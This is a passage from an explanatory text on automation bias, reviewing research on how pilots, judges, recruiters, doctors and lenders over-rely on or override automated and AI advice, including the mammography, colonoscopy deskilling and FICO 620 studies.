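The bail judges in the last section mostly went wrong by overruling a score, whereas the Greek teachers deferred too much and left much of the error in a wrong mark uncorrected. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the advice. Much of the early research on it was done in aviation, where computers had taken over many of the pilot's tasks by the 1990s.

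Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, such as refusing a sound loan because the system rates it as risky. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as approving a loan with forged accounts because no warning appeared.

Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. A complacent loan officer never opens the accounts, while one with automation bias may open them, notice something odd and trust the system anyway. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart, since both officers approve the loan. Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), treats the terms as interchangeable.

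### How researchers measure automation bias

The most common measure in the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed is how often people agree with incorrect advice. On its own, this rate overstates the bias, because some people would have made the same mistake without any advice. If 40% of officers approve a bad loan when the system recommends it, and 25% approve it without a recommendation, the advice accounts for only 15 percentage points. However, Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the difference from a control group was statistically significant.

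Another method is to ask for a first judgement, show the advice, and let the person revise. Researchers then count how many right first judgements people change to wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer gets 800 of 1,000 cases right at first, the advice is wrong in 50 of those 800, and the reviewer follows it in 10 of the 50. Those 10 changes are 1% of all cases, 1.25% of the right first judgements, and 20% of the cases where the reviewer was right at first and the advice was wrong. Published rates can differ a lot just because researchers divided by different totals. If the same advice also led the reviewer to correct 60 of the 200 wrong first judgements, the bias is still real, but the advice did far more good than harm.

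This method may understate the bias in workplaces where the score appears first. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw an AI system's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to accept it when it was wrong.

Researchers often measure deference on numerical estimates by the "weight of advice", the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who puts a risk at 10%, sees a score of 30% and settles on 25% has moved 15 points across a 20-point gap, a weight of 0.75. This is over-reliance only if the score warranted a lower weight.

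### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes the best-known experiment with professionals. About two dozen airline pilots flew a simulated "glass cockpit", in which computer displays replace most of the dials. At one point a message warned of an engine fire, but the other instruments showed no sign of one. Every pilot who received the false message shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

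When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. If an institution asks its reviewers whether they checked the evidence, they may therefore sincerely but wrongly say that they did.

Shutting down the engine may have been more reasonable than it sounds. If ignoring a real fire is 50 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot should shut down the engine whenever the chance of a fire is above about 2%, and a warning message could put the chance that high even when the other readings are normal. The false memories are better evidence of bias than the shutdowns, because they suggest that the pilots were not choosing the safer option after weighing the other readings. The experiment also had no group flying without automation, so it can't show how many problems the same pilots would have missed without it.

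### Monitoring with and without an aid

A second experiment made that comparison. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, and Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker.

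Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average number of correct responses. (The figure for wrong instructions without the aid comes from subtraction.)

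| Type of event | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid worked properly (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no announcement (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

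Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on events where the aid worked, and about six fewer where it failed. But if mistakes on the 12 events where it failed were more than about 1.8 times as serious as the others, the aid did more harm than good.

If the students had followed the aid every time, they would have given 88 correct responses, and by staying vigilant themselves they gained less than one more. They caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but missed five of the events it had handled correctly.

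The students deferred to the aid even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They were not trained pilots, though, and an aid that fails 12 times in 100 is much less reliable than any an airline would accept.

### Second crew members, warnings and accountability

Airlines have two pilots in the cockpit, and many banks require a second signature on large loans. Skitka tested whether a second person helps by having 144 students work on a similar task alone or in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

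The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so the experiment doesn't show that an undistracted second reader is useless. But it gives a reason to doubt that two reviewers who see the same score are independent. If each misses 40% of bad cases independently, both will miss 16% of them, but if they miss cases because they rely on the same score, both could miss close to 40%.

Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference either, and telling people that they must verify did not reliably help. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 but had no effect on missed events. People can check an instruction when it arrives, but to avoid missing events they have to watch everything all the time.

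Making people accountable has had disappointing results. Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from an experiment in which participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. In the first task, participants who had been told that they were responsible for the decision clicked about 15 times in one of the detailed views, compared with 12 in the control group, which was not a significant increase. Those who had been warned that the system made errors clicked about 22 times.

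### China Airlines Flight 006

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one of its four engines lost power. The plane slowed, and the autopilot kept the wings roughly level by making larger and larger control inputs. The captain left the autopilot on while the crew dealt with the engine. When he disconnected it, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

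The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 1986 that the captain had been preoccupied with the engine and had failed to monitor his flight instruments. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. The autopilot had masked the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could. One accident can show how over-reliance causes harm but not how often it does, because nobody investigates the flights on which trusting the autopilot turned out well.

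### Less effort

The simplest explanation for deference is that checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

A better system could lead to worse decisions if people check its advice less when they expect fewer errors. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows how with a simple model. A recruiter gets a benefit of 1 for a correct decision and can guarantee one by studying the application, but the effort reduces the benefit by C. The recruiter will therefore study it only if the probability that the AI's advice is wrong is greater than C.

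Suppose studying an application reduces the recruiter's payoff by C = 0.10. If the advice has a 12% chance of being wrong on every application, the recruiter studies them all and makes no mistakes. If an improved AI system is wrong only 8% of the time, the recruiter accepts its advice every time, and 8% of the decisions are wrong. The recruiter's average payoff rises from 0.90 to 0.92, but the employer is worse off. This happens in the model without anyone being biased, because the recruiter does the work of checking and the employer bears most of the harm from a mistake.

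Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. The applications used data from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability. The recruiters were told to judge applicants on that ability alone, so Dell'Acqua could check their answers against the survey. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned them to receive no AI advice or advice from a weaker, a stronger or a perfect system, and they knew which kind they had.

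Recruiters with the stronger AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. They also spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using the stronger AI. Their tendency to think for themselves also hurt their performance when the AI was perfect.

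Dell'Acqua concludes that an employer may sometimes do better with a lower-quality AI system. This holds only if the employer is committed to keeping a recruiter in the process. If the stronger system without a recruiter outperforms a recruiter using the weaker one, the employer would do better to use the stronger system alone.

### Rare errors

If an automated system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who handles 20 cases a day will see an average of one error in a five-day week. If a proper check takes half an hour, the reviewer must spend an average of 50 hours on checks per error, and on most days will find none. Whether that time is well spent depends on the harm an error would do, but from day to day, checking seems like a waste of time.

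A more reliable system may therefore increase automation bias while reducing the total number of mistakes. If a system is wrong in 12% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors without overturning any correct answers, 6% of decisions are wrong. If an improved version is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers simply accept its advice, 1% of decisions are wrong. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the loss of attention outweighed the improvement in the advice, but a large enough improvement can outweigh the loss of attention.

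Rare errors also make it hard to tell how good a reviewer is. A reviewer who catches three of the ten errors in 1,000 cases might be careless or unlucky.

### The aid's authority

People may also defer because they think automated advice is better than their own judgement. Romeo and Conti's review describes an experiment in which participants played an economic game and decided whether to cooperate with a partner. They relied more on advice labelled as coming from an AI system, even when it contradicted other information they had. Another study in the review found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they don't usually do with human colleagues. A loan officer who has used one good scoring system might therefore trust a new one before seeing evidence that it is accurate.

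Other evidence suggests that people do not give advice more weight because it comes from a machine. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* discusses three studies by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in which participants used numerical predictions to make employment decisions about teachers. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same kind of prediction from a human expert. In the third study, the participants were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

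This doesn't show that the participants used the predictions well, since people can also defer too much to human experts. According to Romeo and Conti, participants in this research followed advice selectively. When teachers had similarly low scores, participants were more willing to end the contract of one with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch-sounding name.

### Protection from blame

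A judge may take all the blame if someone released against a recommendation commits a crime, but can share it with whoever designed the recommendation if the release was recommended. Albright looked for this effect in Kentucky, where judges setting bail already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. From June 2011 a new policy also recommended that they not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk, while the state continued to calculate risk in the same way.

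Lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, who got no such recommendation. But the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring, so the recommendation was not the only change. To separate the two effects, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The change in bail decisions at that boundary after the policy began suggested that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk line.

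Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so the label added little information.

The cut-off formula from earlier shows how blame could have this effect. Let B now be the judge's own gain from a release that goes well, and L the judge's own loss from one that goes badly. If B is 1 and L is 4, the judge releases defendants without money bail if their risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the recommendation removes half the blame, L falls to 2 and the cut-off rises to 33%, so the judge becomes more lenient without changing any belief about the defendant.

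Albright's data are consistent with this explanation but don't measure blame directly. Judges may have complied because they thought the state's policy was legitimate, or because following a recommendation is quicker than thinking about each case. The result also doesn't show automation bias in the strict sense, since many of the additional lenient decisions may have been right. It does show that adding a recommendation to a score can change decisions substantially, even when the recommendation contains no new information about the defendant.

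### From the cockpit to the file

Pilots monitor many instruments at once, often for hours, whereas a loan officer or a judge usually decides one case at a time. Researchers used to think that automation bias arose mainly when people were doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically when people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring and the advice was hard to verify. Deciding whether to approve a file fits that description quite well, so commission errors probably occur there as well as in the cockpit.

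Omission errors carry over less directly from aviation to approval decisions, because a reviewer who has to decide every case can't miss one completely. But many institutions use a score to decide which cases get a close look, as the Dutch tax authority did with benefit applications. A bad case with a low risk score may then never be examined, much like a gauge that enters the red zone without setting off an alarm.

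The experimental tasks also had an unusually clear right answer. Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges that were always correct, so following the aid when the gauges contradicted it was plainly a mistake. A loan officer can check the score only against the applicant's accounts and their own impressions, both of which may be less reliable than the score. The earlier evidence on formulas and experts suggests that the officer should often defer, and an observer may not be able to tell sensible deference from bias in a single case.

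Feedback is also slower in an office. A pilot who trusts a faulty autopilot may find out within minutes, whereas a loan takes months or years to go bad. Pilots have a strong reason to be careful because their own lives are at risk, and the simulator experiments could not reproduce that risk.

### How general is the bias?

Reviews of automation bias generally find it in many fields. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports that Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 papers in 2012 and called the bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. Healthcare was the largest area, and others included finance, national security and public administration. Most of the studies found some over-reliance, though professional expertise usually gave some protection. Three found no automation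 bias and attributed their results to people's tendency to accept advice that confirms what they already believe.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, by contrast, see no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. Judges override them often, the Dane County trial found no change in error rates, and the influence of Virginia's scores faded over time. Even in a laboratory study of bail predictions, participants changed their answer in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

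Part of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers chose their studies. Romeo and Conti included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, and researchers who study a bias tend to design experiments in which it can appear. These experiments often include far more wrong advice than a working system would give. They are good evidence that people can over-rely on automated advice, but weak evidence of how often this happens at work.

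However, frequent overrides don't show that judges are free of the bias. A judge who overrides 30% of recommendations at random still follows 70% of the wrong ones. Testing for the bias requires measuring how judges respond when the advice is wrong, which most of the court studies can't do.

An older study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl examined cases in which people had miscalculated the sentences recommended by official guidelines. According to Albright, it found that these errors, whether too high or too low, affected the sentences judges imposed. The guidelines were a simpler tool than a modern risk score, but the finding suggests that bad recommendations can influence judges. By contrast, the call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the screening tool when a glitch had produced the wrong score.

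The size of the bias therefore seems to depend heavily on the setting, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that it varies with the task, the interface design and how accountable people are. Judges have their own information about the case and a strong sense that the decision is theirs, and most of the scores they see are only moderately accurate, so they may well defer less than somebody watching gauges. Researchers could test this directly by showing judges some deliberately wrong recommendations, but few courts would allow that with real defendants, so researchers will probably have to keep relying on accidental errors.

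## Deference to AI advice in medicine

Medical researchers can safely test how people respond to wrong advice by attaching it to old scans whose correct reading is known, because no patient's treatment depends on the answer.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The researchers had simulated the system and controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

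| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced group consisted of 11 radiologists who had been reading mammograms for an average of five months. They were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

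The drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm that wrong advice did, because it compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, so the experiment can't show how often radiologists are swayed in a real clinic.

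In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience protected readers better here than in the mammogram experiment, though 30 readings per group is not many.

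These were commission errors. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that the scan was clear.

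Training doctors about AI may not stop them from deferring to its wrong advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the model's normal suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. Some apparent automation bias is therefore probably ordinary deference to advice.

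### An AI system that gets steadily worse

A medical AI system can also work well for months and then deteriorate, for example because of a software fault or a change in its input data. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors still working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system.

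The participants read that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had edited its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound on the screen came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue that something was broken.

The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three they did better than the AI, so they were catching some of its errors. But they still did worse in those blocks than participants who judged without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) said without being prompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had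 become less reliable.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had expected judging first, a form of "cognitive forcing", to help, because people who have already worked out their own answer should find it easier to spot bad advice. The group's first answers had not become measurably worse over the four blocks, so they were changing right answers to wrong ones. With only 24 people in each group, the difference may be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that judging first fails to help than that it does harm.

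One reason may be that when a doctor and an AI disagree, the doctor knows that one of them is wrong but not which. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. They will disagree on 30% of cases if the AI is right 90% of the time, and on 75% if it is always wrong. The doctor will notice the extra disagreements but, without learning the right answers, may blame their own hearing.

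The participants' ratings fit this explanation. Among those who judged first, confidence in the first answer fell before trust in the AI, although the answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. They present this as tentative because they had not planned the analysis to test it.

The experiment was artificial in several ways. More than a third of the participants were students, and nobody could examine a patient or see other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. The last block combined useless advice with mismatched sound and pictures, so the researchers can't separate their effects. Few real systems would go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A slower decline would give doctors more time to notice, but each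 change would be smaller, so it isn't clear whether they would do better.

### Lost skill in colonoscopy

Relying on AI could also make doctors worse at working without it. The main evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

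In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

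This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients were also slightly younger, although adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

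The detection rate with AI is a further reason to doubt that using it weakened the doctors' skills. Randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points. In the Polish centres, the rate was 25.3% with AI, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Either doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience had lost so much skill within three months that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had lowered detection both with and without AI. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer.

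Other researchers responded quickly. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but called it "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay attention to other things, which is dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

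A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three phases. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' rate was no better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

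The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. When researchers measured their performance without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. AI might make doctors less attentive while they are used to having it, and this effect could disappear once they no longer have it. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a small loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors, because they were gaining practice throughout and some did few colonoscopies in the last phase. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) is a letter about a Japanese study in which doctors worked both with and without AI. It reports no sign of lost skill there either, but urges caution because studies of the question differ so much in method.

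### AI-supported breast screening

The evidence that medical AI helps is stronger than the evidence that it harms, at least for spotting abnormalities in images. The largest test, a Swedish trial called MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also used the AI to help detect cancers.

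Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

If radiologists relaxed too much when the AI gave a low score, they would clear more women who had cancer, which is a false approval. Many of those cancers would be found before the next screening, as "interval cancers". *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the AusDoc headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% overstates the result.

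Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so using AI did not raise the rate of false alarms.

The benefit of the extra detections is less clear. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have been found then or later, at a more advanced stage, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

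The MASAI results are consistent with the experiments that used wrong AI suggestions. Some radiologists in the trial may well have missed cancers because the AI scored them low, but it helped radiologists find more than enough others to compensate. Its advice was also easy to check, since radiologists could look again at the spots it marked. The trial tested one AI system in one national programme, and another hospital might not get the same balance of missed and found cancers.

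### AI stethoscopes that doctors stopped using

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial described by Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had a median of 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are much better than GPT-4, so ignoring their advice could now do more harm.

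Sometimes doctors stop using the tool. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 205 British general practices to continue usual care or to receive stethoscopes that use AI to detect heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and heart valve disease. The protocol let doctors decide when to use the stethoscopes. The 96 practices that received them had about 702,000 patients and recorded 12,725 examinations with them in a year.

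Practices with the AI stethoscopes did not diagnose more heart failure than other practices. Their rate was 0.94 times as high, with a margin of error from 0.86 to 1.02. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices with the device had stopped using it or used it infrequently. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker explains that the device added steps to appointments and did not connect well with electronic health records.

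The researchers believe the stethoscope works when doctors use it. Patients examined with it were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices, and 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. But the biostatistician Thomas Lumley objects in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that this comparison is no longer randomised. It also covers only about half of the patients examined with the device. Doctors chose whom to examine, and they may have chosen patients whose hearts they were already concerned about, who would have been more likely to get a diagnosis with any stethoscope.

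Two-thirds of the people whom the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. That may be acceptable for a quick first test, since a blood test or scan follows, but it gives a busy doctor another reason not to use the device. TRICORDER does not show whether the practices abandoned a helpful tool or one that was not worth the trouble.

### Higher average accuracy with new errors

AI advice can reduce the total number of errors and still cause errors that doctors would not have made alone. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have cancer. Without AI, its doctors miss 10 cancers and recall 100 healthy people for further tests. With AI, they find four of those 10 cancers and avoid 50 of the unnecessary recalls. But they miss eight cancers they would have found alone, because the AI did not mark them, and recall 10 healthy people they would otherwise have cleared.

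| | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 10 | 14 |
| Healthy people recalled | 100 | 60 |
| Total errors | 110 | 74 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 92.6% |

Accuracy rises by 3.6 percentage points, but 18 people get a wrong result because of the AI. Overall, the doctors miss four more cancers and recall 40 fewer healthy people for unnecessary tests. If a missed cancer is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary recall, the AI does more harm than good.

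A hospital deciding whether to approve an AI system should look first at the harm from missed disease and false alarms, counted separately, and compare patients whose doctors have the AI with similar patients whose doctors don't. MASAI comes close to this. The comparison should include every patient the system was meant to help, as TRICORDER's main analysis did, because patients don't benefit if their doctors don't use the tool. The AI's accuracy alone is a poor substitute, even when the developer has measured it properly, which Epic did not do for its first sepsis model.

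The hospital also needs to know how well its doctors do when the AI is wrong. If they are right in a share *a* of cases when the AI is right and a share *w* when it is wrong, and the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, their overall accuracy is

(1 − e)a + ew

The inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right 79.7% of the time when the AI was right (*a*) and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong (*w*). If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, the low *w* would barely affect their overall accuracy, which would be about 79%. Suppose they would get 70% right without AI (the experiment didn't measure this). The AI would then help them if it was wrong in less than about 16% of cases, and make them worse above that. This assumes that *a* and *w* stay the same as the AI's error rate changes, which is doubtful because people tend to check less when errors are rare.

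The heart-sound experiment suggests that doctors might not notice when a system passes that point. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to notice, since they can monitor results across many patients while each doctor sees only their own. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals also audit doctors' performance separately with and without AI. A hospital that hasn't measured performance without AI won't know how well its doctors can manage alone if it has to switch off a faulty system, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts in 2020.

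## Credit scores, ratings and risk models in finance

In finance, many of the people who feed data into a risk model, or who have to work within limits based on it, gain when the risk looks low, whereas radiologists don't earn more when an AI misses a tumour. These incentives can make a model that predicted well on past loans fail, because people change their behaviour to get a lower risk estimate.

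### From loan officers to scores

For much of the twentieth century, an American who wanted a mortgage had to convince a loan officer. That changed in the 1990s, when lenders widely adopted the FICO score. The score ranks borrowers by their chance of having a credit problem, anything from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010, *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*).

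Scores are fast and consistent, and lenders can also use formulas to choose better loans. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones the human underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. The gap was wider at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's, so part of the algorithm's advantage may have come from removing that conflict.

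FICO scores summarise only a person's credit history, leaving out income and assets. A lender can add those, because they are "hard" information, which is easy to record and pass on. "Soft" information, such as how secure the applicant's job seems, takes effort to collect, and a buyer of the loan can't easily check it. A lender has more reason to collect soft information if it will bear the loss from a default itself.

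### Loans just above and just below 620

By the 2000s, most American lenders to risky ("subprime") borrowers sold the loans to be bundled into securities, whose buyers received the borrowers' repayments. This practice, called securitisation, grew from under 30% of subprime lending in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had cautioned against lending to people with FICO scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that investors adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, which made a loan to someone with a score of 621 easier to sell than a loan to someone with 619. Borrowers with these two scores are almost equally risky, so if those with 621 default noticeably more often, lenders probably checked them less carefully.

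The researchers studied more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. They focused on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little proof of income and soft information therefore mattered most. There were more than twice as many securitised loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted more often. The difference was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or 10% to 25% of the average two-year default rate of 5%.

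Two further comparisons supported this explanation. Loans with full documentation had a similar cut-off at 600, with twice as many securitised loans above it as below it, but no significant difference in defaults. This is consistent with the explanation if the neglected checks concerned soft information, which matters less when the borrower has documented everything. The second comparison used laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which, according to Keys and colleagues, temporarily made loans harder to securitise. The jump in the number of loans at 620 and the difference in defaults both shrank under the laws and returned after their repeal.

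Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, agree that lenders checked applicants less carefully above a credit score of 620 but dispute the reason. They trace the cut-off to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines on how closely to examine applicants, which spread further through underwriting software. A lender following those guidelines would check less carefully above 620 even if those loans were no easier to sell.

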